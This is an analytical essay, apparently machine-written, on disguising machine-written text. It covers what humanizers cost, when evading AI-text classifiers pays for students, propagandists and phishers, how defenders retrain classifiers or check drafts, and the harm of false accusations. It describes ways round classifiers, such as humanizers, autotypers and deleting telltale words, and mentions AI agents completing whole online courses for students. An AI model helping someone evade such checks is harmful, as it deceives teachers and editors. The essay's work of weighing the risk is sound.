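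A participant in an experiment has agreed to pay attention, whereas a propagandist first has to get it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore treat persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In its simplest form,

people persuaded = people reached × share of them persuaded

If a post persuades one reader in a hundred, it will probably persuade nobody with 57 views and about 1,500 people with 150,000. Even if a perfect disguise doubled that rate, the post with 57 views would persuade only about one person.

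It is also unclear whether labelling propaganda as machine-written would make it less persuasive. Experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* found that people were more open to an opposing argument, and more willing to share it, when they believed it came from AI. Participants may have assumed that a machine had no stake in the argument. A label that also named the Russian state as the sender would presumably have a different effect, but a classifier can't identify the sender. Renée DiResta, one of Goldstein's co-authors, treats it as settled in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion.

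### If platforms start labelling machine text

Disguise matters little on social media today, partly because few platforms do anything about machine-written posts. That could change now that European law requires AI companies to mark their models' output. If a platform showed machine-written posts to fewer people, propagandists could keep their reach by disguising theirs well. Labels could also help disguised posts, because readers might take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the post.

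Operators respond when their methods become known. After OpenAI and Meta exposed the Stop News campaign in 2024, its use of AI-generated images fell drastically, according to a French government agency quoted by OpenAI. The operators who removed long dashes reacted to much weaker pressure than a platform's penalty would create.

The opposing argument is that distribution, rather than authorship, limits these campaigns. The group behind the data centre comments had a private Chinese technology company's social media team working for government clients, and it studied Facebook's defences closely. According to OpenAI, it planned to use believable personas, backup accounts and separate activity on each account so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The operators were worried about losing accounts, and disguising their prose would not have protected those accounts.

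Some methods of spreading posts require no new text. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the Russian state-backed operation Doppelgänger targeted the American midterms and elections in Israel and France. About 50 fake personas published one post each on X. More than 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts in busy conversations an estimated 150,000 times in three days, without adding a word. A text classifier would have had nothing to examine in the quotations. Alethea, which investigates online manipulation, identified the network partly from accounts created in bulk and posts timed to the second. By October 10, X's suspensions had removed about three-quarters of the quotations, and the posts attracted little genuine engagement.

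For social media, the distribution argument fits the evidence better. An account with 827 followers would have had the same trouble finding readers if a skilled writer had written its tweets. Who wrote the text would matter only if labels substantially reduced reach, and platforms would hesitate to impose that penalty while so many honest users post machine-written text.

Disinformation campaigns have more reason to disguise a long machine-written text when someone reads it before publication and can reject it. If African newspapers began rejecting machine-written opinion articles, a campaign using an invented author like Manuel Godsin would need to do more than delete dashes. An editor could still expose the author by searching for his doctorate.

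## What disguise costs and how much harm depends on it

Disguising an article properly has become cheap enough that almost anyone with a reason to do it can afford it, including an operator who can invent a Norwegian doctorate. But the disguise may not be worth the money, and even when it is, it may not harm anyone else.

### Three levels of effort

Editing by hand costs the most per text. To build a set of test texts, Bao and colleagues paid about $2,000, or $8 per text, to have five people from an annotation company revise 250 machine-written texts. They paid about $500, or 65 cents per text, to have three commercial humanizers rewrite 765 texts. The texts in the set average roughly 290 words, so a thousand words cost about $28 by hand and $2.30 by machine. A subscriber who uses a humanizer's full monthly allowance pays closer to $1 per thousand words.

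Hand editing cost more than the commercial tools but disguised the texts less well. Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical test, still identified the hand-edited texts with high accuracy but often failed on the tools' output. This doesn't prove that hand editing is useless, because the editors were following set instructions to revise other people's texts in a second language. A student who reworks a chatbot's essay until it sounds like her would probably do better, but she would also do a good part of the work she used the chatbot to avoid.

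Disguising text with a subscription tool takes minutes and requires no skill. But anyone who cares about accuracy then has to check the output for altered facts and quotations like those Wang and colleagues found, so they save less time.

Custom research systems are the most expensive automatic option. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (Dhingra and Pruthi, September 2026) reported one that cut Pangram's detection rate from 77% to 24%, at up to 30 times the cost per text.

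| Level of effort | Money | Skill | Time | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | About $28 per 1,000 words, or nothing for one's own text | Good command of the language and subject | Perhaps half an hour for 300 words | Small, if the editor knows the subject |
| Subscription tool | About $1 to $2.30 per 1,000 words | None | Minutes, plus any checking | Frequent changes to facts and quotations |
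| Custom research system | About $1 to $4 per text | Specialist | Long to set up, then automatic | About 5% on average, more for some tasks |

The half-hour figure assumes that $8 buys work at $16 an hour. Even the research system's price is no obstacle to a student with one essay, but it would be to somebody posting ten thousand fake reviews, who would pay at least $10,000 instead of about $500 for a subscription tool. The student's obstacle is the expertise needed to use the system, which would no longer be necessary if a company sold the same thing as a one-click tool.

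### When disguise pays

Suppose that someone submits machine-written text without disguising it. They gain a benefit B if it passes and suffer a penalty L if they are caught, meaning that somebody acts on the judgement that a machine wrote it. If the chance of being caught is q₀, the expected result is

(1 − q₀)B − q₀L = B − q₀(B + L)

Disguise lowers the chance of being caught to q₁ and costs c, which includes money, time and any damage to the text. The expected result is now B − q₁(B + L) − c. Subtracting the first result from the second gives

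value of disguise = (q₀ − q₁)(B + L) − c

B and L appear together because someone who is caught loses the benefit as well as paying the penalty.

The chance of being caught is the chance that somebody checks the text, times the chance that the check catches it, times the chance that the flag has consequences. A student might think there is a 50% chance that the teacher runs a classifier, a 90% chance that it catches an undisguised essay and an 80% chance that the teacher acts on the flag. Multiplying these gives q₀ = 36%. If a humanizer cuts the chance of detection from 90% to 10%, q₁ is 4%.

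Where no authorship check exists, q₀ and q₁ are both zero, so disguise gains the actor nothing and its value is −c. The same is true if a check exists but nobody acts on it. Where someone does act on it, the value can fall below −c, because some rewriting makes a text easier to flag.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The last column gives c/(B + L), the smallest reduction in the chance of being caught that would cover the cost.

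| Actor and text | B | L | q₀ | q₁ | c | Value of disguise | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, one essay | $500 | $2,000 | 36% | 4% | $20 | +$780 | 0.8 points |
| Fake-review seller, one review on a marketplace that checks | $2 | $1 | 60% | 30% | $0.05 | +$0.85 | 1.7 points |
| Phisher, one email | $0.20 | $0.02 | 0% | 0% | $0.10 | −$0.10 | 45 points |
| Propagandist, one social media post | $0.50 | $0.10 | 0% | 0% | $0.03 | −$0.03 | 5 points |
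| Propagandist, one article for a newspaper that checks | $300 | $100 | 40% | 10% | $10 | +$110 | 2.5 points |

Almost any working disguise is worth $20 to the student, who has so much at stake. The phisher has so little at stake in each email that disguise wouldn't be worth buying even if mail filters began to look for machine-written text, unless they relied heavily on that signal. The ten cents is the retail price of humanizing 100 words. A free tool would bring the phisher's loss close to zero, but not turn it into a gain. Scammers want a model to make their messages more engaging and less obviously non-native, as OpenAI found in several scams, and undisguised text already does that.

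The propagandist appears twice because whether disguise matters depends on who checks the text, not who wrote it. A propagandist would waste $300,000 disguising ten million posts for platforms that don't check, but would find it worthwhile to disguise one article for an editor who does.

For researchers, c can be much larger than the price of the tool. If a humanizer has a 10% chance of introducing a wrong figure into a paper, and publishing the error would cost the researcher $5,000, that adds $500 to c. The researcher can avoid this risk by spending an evening checking every figure.

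The formula also assumes that people know their chances of being caught. If the student's humanizer has stopped working without her noticing, she pays $20 and is still caught 36% of the time.

### Cheating that disguise makes worthwhile

An actor can also choose to do the work honestly. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) applies the economist Gary Becker's approach to a similar problem, in which people who take on part of a large computation may return made-up results. A rational participant cheats only if the expected return at least matches that of honest work.

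By that test, the invented student wouldn't submit an undisguised essay, because her expected result would be 500 − 0.36 × 2,500, a loss of $400. With the humanizer, she would expect to gain $380. If writing the essay herself is worth $300 to her, after subtracting the value of her weekend, she would cheat only if she could use the humanizer.

Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, study a richer version of this choice, in which a writer decides what share of the work to give a language model and how much to revise the result. A classifier measures one feature of the text, such as stock phrases, while the text's quality depends on many. The writer weighs quality against the penalty for being flagged and the effort of writing and revising.

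They prove that introducing a classifier can make some writers use a model more. This can happen to writers whose text would have been flagged anyway, either because they already used a model a little or because their own prose resembles a machine's. These writers have to remove stock phrases either way, and removing more of them may take only slightly more work, so they may as well let the model write more and benefit from its strengths. Other writers respond by using the model less, and their work can get worse because they lose the model's strengths along with its stock phrases.

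These proofs show that such writers can exist but don't estimate how many do. Jagadeesan and colleagues checked a simpler part of the model against data. Words that suddenly became common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT's release later became rarer, which fits the idea that authors drop a word once readers treat it as a sign of AI. The easiest disguise, deleting a few notorious words, may therefore be widespread among people who have never heard of a humanizer.

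### From the actor's gain to everyone else's loss

The value of disguise, meaning what the actor gains, can differ widely from the added harm, meaning what other people lose because the disguise worked. For example, a chemist writing in a second language may gain a great deal by hiding that AI polished their writing, where that is permitted, without harming anyone.

Added harm closely resembles the "marginal risk" that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes for judging open-weight models. Marginal risk is the risk such a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology, and analysts must account for existing defences and how easily they could improve. The added harm of disguise is the harm beyond what the same actor could do with undisguised machine text or by paying a person to write.

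Let D be the harm to other people when one machine-written text passes. If the actor would have submitted the text even without disguise, disguise adds an expected harm of (q₀ − q₁)D. If the actor would otherwise have been deterred, disguise adds (1 − q₁)D, which is larger.

A hypothetical group of 100 students who would cheat if they felt safe illustrates how much deterrence matters. Suppose that without disguise, 60 of them are deterred and 40 submit machine-written essays. With the chances used above, about 26 of those essays pass. With a humanizer available, all 100 students submit machine-written essays and 96 pass. Of the 70 additional essays that pass, 13 come from students who would have cheated anyway and been caught, and 57 come from students who would otherwise have written their own. Those 57 would not appear in a university's misconduct records, so the records would badly understate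 the effect of disguise.

The split depends on the share of people deterred, which no one has measured well. 42% of British undergraduates said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI, but that figure includes students who were put off permitted uses.

### What a propagandist saved in 2023

For propaganda, researchers have estimated the cost of writing much more carefully than the cost of disguise. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, some researchers argued that influence operations were already so cheap that language models wouldn't save them money. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, tested this by modelling what a campaign pays for short social media posts. The model's figures for wages and output come mainly from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms. Its estimate of how much language models speed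 up writing comes from studies of programmers using coding assistants.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41–9.53 |
| k | Posts a person writes in an hour | 5–25 |
| s | How many times faster it is to generate and review a post than to write one | 2–10 |
| i | Cost of running the model, per post | $0.0006–0.024 |
| p | Share of the model's posts that are usable | Varied |
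| d | Chance that the provider detects misuse, per post | Varied |
| F | Cost of each detection, such as setting up a new account | 0.5–2 hours' wages |

A handwritten post costs w/k, on average $0.44. If a person reviews the model's posts and discards the bad ones, each usable post costs

(w/(s·k) + i + d·F) / p

Without monitoring, d is zero. Running the model costs little compared with wages, so the model saves money roughly when p is greater than 1/s. If reviewing is six times as fast as writing, about one usable post in six is enough. Allowing for all the uncertainty, Musser put the break-even point at 25% on average. A model whose posts were usable 75% of the time would save about $3 million over ten million posts, around two-thirds of the cost of writing. The 95% range runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million, so a saving is likely but its size is uncertain.

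Monitoring by the provider raises the cost of every post. If propagandists could only use monitored models, a 4% chance of detection per post would cancel the saving from that model. A chance below 0.1% would hardly matter. But propagandists can switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. If it works 90% as well, even the best monitoring costs them less than $250,000 over the whole campaign. (Another estimate in the paper, for a similar pair of models, averages $740,000.)

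In a summary for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Musser separates this monitoring from detection on social media. By the time a platform removes a post, the propagandist has paid for it, so the model has no term for AI-text classifiers or the cost of evading them. Adding that cost wouldn't change the result much. Musser's posts are about 30 words long, so humanizing one at retail prices would cost three cents. Humanizing ten million posts would cost $300,000, a tenth of the estimated saving.

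Models have become much cheaper since then, but running them was never the main expense. The bigger change is that a campaign may no longer need people to review its posts. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that small models on ordinary hardware could write political messages in the voice of an invented persona, and that software could evaluate the results without human raters. Without reviewers, ten million posts would cost between $6,000 and $240,000 even at Musser's 2023 prices, compared with about $4.4 million by hand. The saving can't grow much further, because it can't exceed the cost of writing the posts by hand.

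Operators who skip the review can leave evidence that a machine wrote their texts. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) finds leaked prompts in texts from a real influence campaign, which even a careless reviewer would probably have removed. The texts most likely came from Meta's Llama 3 family of open-weight models, so no provider was in a position to notice. Even when an operation uses a provider's models, the provider may see only part of it. OpenAI said in February 2026 that malicious actors may use different models at different points in their work.

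*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* criticises Musser's analysis for leaving out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation, which probably exceeds the cost of writing. Musser acknowledges this in the paper. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's budget, cutting the cost of writing by two-thirds reduces the total by only 13%.

### Does cheap disguise make the threat serious?

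People who think so can cite *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which argues that the cost and speed of writing used to limit influence operations, which needed large budgets and many staff, but that models now supply persuasive text in dozens of languages for very little money. Disguising machine-written text has become just as cheap.

They are right that disguise costs little, but that only makes c small. If q₀ is zero, a disguise achieves the same amount whatever it costs.

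*Puppets or partners? (2026)* describes a kind of campaign that could make disguise matter more. In what it calls cyborg propaganda, an organiser has a model write the same message in many ways for real volunteers to post. Once the organiser has built the system, thousands of unique messages cost almost nothing. Platforms usually catch campaigns by finding fake accounts, but these accounts belong to real people, so the wording may be one of the few clues left. Disguising the text would remove that clue.

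A platform may still be unwilling to act on the clue, because a volunteer who posts a machine-written message may sincerely agree with it. Evidence that one organisation coordinated the volunteers would be a better reason to intervene, but a classifier can't provide it.

The opposing position is that hardly any harm depends on getting past a classifier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023) argues that bad actors struggle to distribute malicious content, not to generate it. Its companion essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, says that generative AI "merely gives bad actors a cost reduction, not new capabilities". *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that cheaper writing may save phishing attackers too little compared with the other bottlenecks they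 face. It also allows for another explanation, that laboratory studies don't measure what attackers want.

The sceptics evidently underestimated how quickly criminals would adopt the models. Machines now seem to write about half of all spam, which suggests that spammers found the saving worthwhile. But machine writing spread through spam without much disguise, which supports the sceptics on the narrower question of evasion.

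Other evidence for the sceptics is weaker than it looks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found little evidence of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale. But a well-disguised campaign would leave little evidence, so this finding can't rule one out. The sceptics' arguments also concern fraud and propaganda, and don't apply to a classroom, where the teacher is assessing the writing itself and a humanizer evades the check that would have caught the cheating.

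The sceptics also face a more awkward objection. Perhaps so few institutions check for machine-written text because they expect people to evade the check. If so, disguise does unseen harm by making an otherwise useful defence not worth buying.

Even if nobody could fool a classifier, mail providers and social media platforms still wouldn't block everything it flagged, because so many honest people use chatbots too. Washington State University, which dropped its classifier, was worried about false accusations, and these could still happen with a classifier that caught every machine-written text. In these cases, evasion isn't what stops organizations from relying on classifiers. Marketplaces are harder to judge, because one that had a classifier nobody could fool might decide to remove machine-written reviews and accept the loss of some honest ones.

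### Where disguise adds the most harm

We can use the same thought experiment to rank the settings. The more an unbeatable classifier would reduce harm in a setting, the more harm disguise adds there now. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured D in any of these settings. It compares the total harm in each setting, not the harm per text.

| Setting | What would change if nobody could disguise machine text | Added harm now |
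|---|---|---|
| Coursework, where teachers run a classifier and act on it | Many cheats would write their own work; some would hire a ghostwriter | Largest |
| Papers and grant applications under rules against machine-written prose | Venues could enforce their rules, and fabricated work would lose some of its cover | Substantial, but in fewer texts |
| Peer review and admissions essays | Editors and admissions officers could enforce their rules, if they began to check | Moderate |
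| Fake reviews | A marketplace could force sellers back to human writers | Small today, possibly large where a marketplace checks |
| Opinion articles sent to newspapers | Editors could reject some invented authors sooner | Small |
| Romance scams and job applications | A few victims and employers might be warned | Small |
| Social media propaganda | Platforms would still have to find the fake accounts | Close to none |
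| Phishing | Filters would still have to find the fraud | Close to none |

Coursework comes first because the text is actually checked, the penalty for being caught is serious, and there are very many writers, most of whom could do the work honestly. The harm would be smaller if most teachers ignored classifiers, as many universities now advise. A single paper or grant application could do more harm than a single piece of coursework, because a fabricated study can mislead other scientists for years. But disguising the prose is only part of what a fabricator has to do, and reviewers can still ask for the data.

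Fake reviews are the least certain entry in the table. They could move near the top if one large marketplace began removing machine-written reviews, even without any advance in evasion.

Phishing probably does more damage overall than everything above it, but it comes last because almost none of that damage depends on hiding that a machine wrote the email.

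## How defenders respond when text can be disguised

Teachers and editors can respond to disguised text by improving their classifiers or by looking for evidence that stays the same when a text is rewritten. Banks, marketplaces and social media platforms mostly look for such evidence, since they never relied much on classifiers. Every response puts some burden on people who did nothing wrong.

### Retraining on humanized text

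Masrour and colleagues, the Pangram researchers who examined 19 humanizers, measured how much training on humanized text improves a classifier. They trained one classifier without humanized text and another, DAMAGE, with a small amount of it. They also humanized some human-written documents and still labelled them as human, so that the network would learn to ignore a humanizer's changes. Then they tested both classifiers on school and university essays, many by people writing in a second language.

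| Result | Without humanized examples | DAMAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Humanized machine essays caught, threshold 0.5 | 73.1% | 97.5% |
| Human essays flagged, threshold 0.5 | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| Humanized machine essays caught, threshold set to flag 5% of human essays | 95.7% | 98.3% |

At the default threshold, DAMAGE caught far more humanized essays but flagged about 12 times as many human ones. If 200 of 1,000 essays were machine-written and humanized, switching to DAMAGE would catch about 49 more of them and wrongly flag about 25 more human-written essays. Much of the improvement seems to have come from flagging more essays of both kinds, because when both classifiers could flag 5% of human essays, retraining raised the share of humanized essays caught by less than three percentage points (last row).

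The researchers also trained a humanizer specifically to beat DAMAGE, which still caught 93% of its output. That is encouraging, but a company that makes its money from evasion would probably try harder than the classifier's makers did.

Vendors say little about how well their current products handle humanized text. Pangram's *How students try to avoid AI detection* claims above 90% accuracy on every humanizer it tested. Turnitin added humanizer detection in August 2025 and has since announced twice that its classifier catches more machine text while keeping false positives low. Its release notes, *AI writing detection model*, give no catch rate for any of these updates.

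Independent tests have produced conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram remained largely accurate on text rewritten by StealthGPT, while other classifiers' results varied from case to case. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram missed nearly everything Undetectable AI had rewritten. The two tests used different humanizers, texts and versions of Pangram, so both could be right, but the second shows that Pangram's claim doesn't hold for every kind of text. A teacher who tried a few humanizers for Tech & Learning found that one left a text's score at 100% and another lowered it to 66%.

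Retraining therefore works best against students who buy a well-known humanizer and can't test the result on the teacher's classifier, and works badly against new humanizers and custom systems. It also comes too late for some texts, because Turnitin doesn't apply updates to old reports unless someone resubmits the work. But anyone can run a published paper through a better classifier years later.

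### Detecting ideas instead of wording

A humanizer changes a text's wording but usually keeps its argument. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) try to detect machine-written text from what it says rather than how it is worded. They had language models reduce a million web documents to outlines of what each part said, then reword the outlines to remove the original phrasing. They trained a classifier on these outlines, using Pangram's verdicts on the full documents as the correct answers.

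When the researchers paraphrased machine-written documents sentence by sentence, IdeaLens classified about 98% of them the same way as before, which suggests that ordinary humanizers would have difficulty evading it. It was also less likely than Pangram 4 to flag permitted editing. After a language model had made minor corrections to human essays, IdeaLens flagged 0.5% of them and Pangram 4 flagged 54.6%, once the researchers had reduced Pangram's three labels to two.

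But IdeaLens has trouble with new models. It caught only 51% of stories by Claude Opus 5, while Pangram 4 caught 99%. It also looks for machine-generated ideas, while many teachers want to know whether a machine wrote the prose. A student who gives a chatbot a detailed outline and hands in the resulting prose would usually pass, since IdeaLens flagged only 7% of such texts. A student who takes a chatbot's plot and writes every sentence herself would probably be flagged, which would be a false accusation unless the rule covers ideas. IdeaLens flagged 68% of 50 stories that people wrote this way.

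### Records of how a text was made

Process evidence includes drafts, version history and keystroke records. Rachael Zeleny, the writing program director at the University of Baltimore, recommended an app that replays a student's revisions in Google Docs and counts the edits, pastes and minutes spent. She told the *Washington Post* that the app was obviously surveillance and "a Band-Aid", but she saw no better option for a university where some students study online and on their own schedule (Tiku, 2026, *These teachers fight AI cheating*).

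Checking a document's version history catches a student who pastes in 1,000 words. It works less well against a student who uses an autotyper, a program that enters finished text gradually. The Oman Observer quotes one vendor's promise of "believable typos and fixes" that continue while the student is away from the computer. That promise is advertising, and nobody seems to have measured how often autotypers fool teachers. Still, a normal-looking version history is now weaker evidence of honest work than it was before these programs existed.

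More detailed typing records help only partly. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, found that typing rhythm can show that a person typed a text but not that they composed it. A threshold strict enough to reject many of the fakes also rejected 16% of honest typists, and more than half of the most realistic fakes still passed.

*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026) proposes comparing typing rhythm with content. People tend to pause longer at more complex content when they are composing, and do so much less when they are copying. The correlation between complexity and pauses was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This comparison could make faking harder, but an honest student who types up their own handwritten draft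 is also copying, and the method can't show who wrote the draft.

Honest people give up some privacy when they provide process evidence, and some can't provide it at all. A student who dictates an essay, or who writes offline and pastes in the result, may leave the same record as a cheat. Process evidence therefore works better as a defence than as a routine requirement. A writer with weeks of drafts can use them to answer a false flag, as NeurIPS allowed some authors to do, but a lack of drafts doesn't prove cheating. A teacher can also ask why a paragraph disappeared between two drafts, which a student who wrote the essay can usually explain and one who left an autotyper running probably can't.

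### Changing the task

A disguised or ghostwritten essay is of little use to a student who has to explain the argument aloud or write it in a supervised room. Ma (2025), in *Colleges should go ‘medieval’ on students to beat AI cheating*, reports that Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University, would like universities to move toward such assessments.

The best evidence for oral exams is indirect. In the mathematics trial that Ansari cites, the exam revealed a gap in students' learning that practising with AI had hidden. The trial doesn't show that oral exams reduce cheating or measure a student's ability as fairly as an essay does.

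A ten-minute oral exam for each of 120 students takes 20 hours, but a teacher may not need to examine everyone. The invented student in the cost calculation expected to gain $380 by cheating with a humanizer, compared with $300 for writing the essay herself. Suppose her teacher also questions a random 10% of the class, which takes two hours, and the questions always expose a cheat. Her chance of being caught rises from 4% to 13.6% and her expected gain from cheating drops to $140, so she does better to write the essay. The result depends on invented figures and a teacher who is never fooled, but it shows that occasional questioning can deter a student even when the classifier is nearly useless.

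Oral and supervised exams disadvantage some honest students in other ways. Some speak badly under pressure or in a second language, and some have a disability that makes a timed exam unfair. Students with jobs may have chosen an online course because they can't attend at fixed times. A supervised exam also can't replace a dissertation, whose purpose is to test months of independent work.

Other teachers are redesigning assignments that students do at home. In one of Zeleny's assignments, students debate book bans with chatbots that play characters at a school board meeting, and the instructor can see both sides of the conversation. In place of some research papers and business proposals, she asks for chat transcripts, a handwritten outline and a video in which students reflect on the work. Andrew Zeiser, who teaches supply chain management at John Carroll University, has students play a business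 simulation and explain their decisions. Tiku interviewed a dozen such educators in September 2026, when the school year was just starting and it was too early for results.

These assignments make cheating harder but not impossible. A student can copy out a chatbot's outline by hand or read its reflections aloud on camera. Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin, warns that AI agents, programs that can operate a computer, can log in to a school's online system and take whole courses for a student. She wants developers to make agents refuse to do this, or at least identify themselves to the school. Perplexity, which makes one of these tools, rejected the idea on security grounds. Process-based assignments that a student completes alone online are therefore much weaker protection against cheating than a conversation with a teacher who knows the subject.

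Journals and funders can't supervise every author's writing, but they can ask for data, question authors about their methods and contact the institutions those authors name.

### Defences that ignore authorship

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told KQED that the company's first customers were websites trying to find and delete fake reviews. The company later noticed people with university email addresses pasting in dozens of student papers. But the better defences against most fraud and disinformation don't depend on who or what wrote the text.

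| Defence | What the defender examines | Whom it obstructs | Cost to honest people | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Documents, professional registers, live interviews | False job applicants, fake lawyers, invented experts | Lost privacy, delays, exclusion of people without papers | Stolen or borrowed identities |
| Account behaviour | Shared servers, accounts created in bulk, posts timed together | Propagandists, spammers, sellers of fake reviews | Wrongful suspensions, for example of real campaigners who post together | Patient operators, recruited volunteers |
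| Payment controls | New recipients, changed bank details, unusual amounts | Scammers | Delayed payments and extra phone calls | Victims who trust the scammer and insist on paying |
| AI providers' records | Prompts and patterns of use | Anyone who uses the provider's models | The provider examines private conversations | Open-weight models, work split between several providers |

A humanizer doesn't help against any of these defenses. In business email compromise, for example, the whole fraud may consist of one polite email with a supplier's "new" bank details. Suppose a company receives 500 requests a year to change such details, two of them fraudulent, and an employee spends ten minutes phoning each supplier on a number already on file. The calls take about 83 hours a year. However human the emails sound, the calls are well worth making if each fraud would have cost $50,000.

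Identity checks are useful when the harm comes from someone falsely claiming to be a particular person or professional, as with Manuel Godsin's invented doctorate. They would be a bad way to police ordinary social media posts, because dissidents and whistle-blowers often have to stay anonymous. A platform can examine how accounts behave without learning anyone's name. Alethea identified much of the Doppelgänger network by examining account behaviour.

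Providers can learn things from their records that nobody could learn from the text, such as that a single prompt produced tweets posted on six accounts. An operator who moves to an open-weight model leaves no such records but still needs accounts, an audience and sometimes a bank, so platforms and banks can step in.

### The cost of a false accusation

A university worried about humanizers may lower its classifier's threshold or act on scores it used to ignore. Either change increases the number of honest writers who are flagged. The size of the increase depends on whose writing the classifier examines, because a threshold that works for one group can fail badly for another.

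*Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts the best-known example, a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Seven classifiers wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and all seven flagged the same 18 essays. That figure is out of date for the leading products in English, and Isley and colleagues found no sign of such a bias in GPTZero. Classifiers can still fail badly in other languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available classifier flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and generally scored human text as more machine-like than machine text.

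In 2024 the Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct, about 90% of them involving AI, according to internal documents described in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). Bergin (2025) reports that one accused student, Madeleine, was finishing a nursing degree and applying for jobs when the university emailed her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" during the six-month investigation.

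The university's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, replied that the figures were "substantially overstated" and that investigators had dismissed around a quarter of referrals. Even if there were only 3,000 referrals, about 750 would have been dismissed. A dismissal does not prove that a student was innocent, and some students whose cases continued may have been innocent too. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI-text classifier in March 2025.

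Defenders of classifiers argue that a flag should only open an inquiry. Turnitin warns against using a score as the sole basis for punishing a student. ACU's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* similarly told staff to use the Turnitin score with caution and to submit supporting evidence. On this view, the dismissals show that the inquiries worked, because investigators cleared people whom the software had flagged.

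That is a good argument for investigating before punishing, but an investigation can also harm a student. Madeleine could have lost a job because of her transcript, whatever the outcome. The University of Melbourne also calls a Turnitin score only one piece of evidence, but its student union, UMSU, describes a student who was accused four months after handing in an essay, when the next semester was well under way. By then a student may have lost drafts or forgotten why they chose a particular phrase.

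An inquiry can also be a formality. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay that Turnitin scored as 100% AI-generated. He said he had used Grammarly but AI hadn't written the essay, and he sent the university results from two other classifiers that both gave a 0% chance of AI. The official who found him responsible also rejected his appeal. In January 2026, the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026) annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record.

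The judge's first reason was that Newby's professor had undermined his own accusation. After the official found Newby responsible, the professor advised Newby by email to remind the official that AI hadn't written the essay. The judge held that this email left the finding without a valid basis. The process was also unfair, because Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser and a real appeal, and the official hadn't considered his evidence. The judge didn't decide whether classifiers are accurate. The two clean scores contradicted the main evidence against Newby, and a fair inquiry would have had to address them. They didn't prove that he wrote the essay, since a classifier can miss machine text.

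A fair inquiry is quick, has different people decide the case and hear the appeal, and doesn't withhold the student's results in the meantime. It also takes staff time, so a university that lowers its threshold for investigating will need more investigators or give each case less attention.

Some honest writers try to avoid being falsely accused of using AI. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, describes people changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation so that careful prose won't look machine-made. Their readers get worse writing as a result, a harm that won't appear in misconduct records.

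### Making innocent writing look machine-made

Someone can also use a classifier's weaknesses against an honest writer. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues described this as spoofing, or producing text without AI that a classifier still flags. A rival could discredit an author this way, for example by sending an editor a doctored copy of the author's work.

Shill and Nandi measured how often open research classifiers flag human texts as machine-written after changes that a reader can't see on the page. They used thresholds that flag 1% of unaltered human texts. The average log-probability test flagged 98% of the altered texts, and Binoculars flagged 62%. On a second collection, two classifiers flagged all 1,440 human texts. More accurate classifiers weren't necessarily harder to mislead. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered texts when it used one language model, but 99.9% when it used a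 stronger pair that separated ordinary human and machine text more accurately.

This abuse is easy to counter. When Shill and Nandi cleaned the altered texts before scoring them, the log-probability test's false positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1%. A classifier's operator can clean every submission the same way with almost no harm to honest writers, as long as the cleaning is careful. A broader clean-up that replaced many more characters increased false positives on ordinary human text for four of the nine classifiers. Shill and Nandi didn't test commercial products, so it isn't clear whether those need the same protection.

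Cleaning the text can't help if the accuser has had a model reword it or has added a forged watermark. The author then needs the original file or an earlier draft to show that the words have changed. An editor who receives an anonymous accusation should therefore compare the accuser's copy with the author's submission before running either through a classifier.

An accuser may not need to alter the text. Hungarian influencers attacked the opposition's campaign document using only screenshots from an unreliable classifier. Testing that classifier on a few old books would have discredited the accusation without any help from the document's authors.
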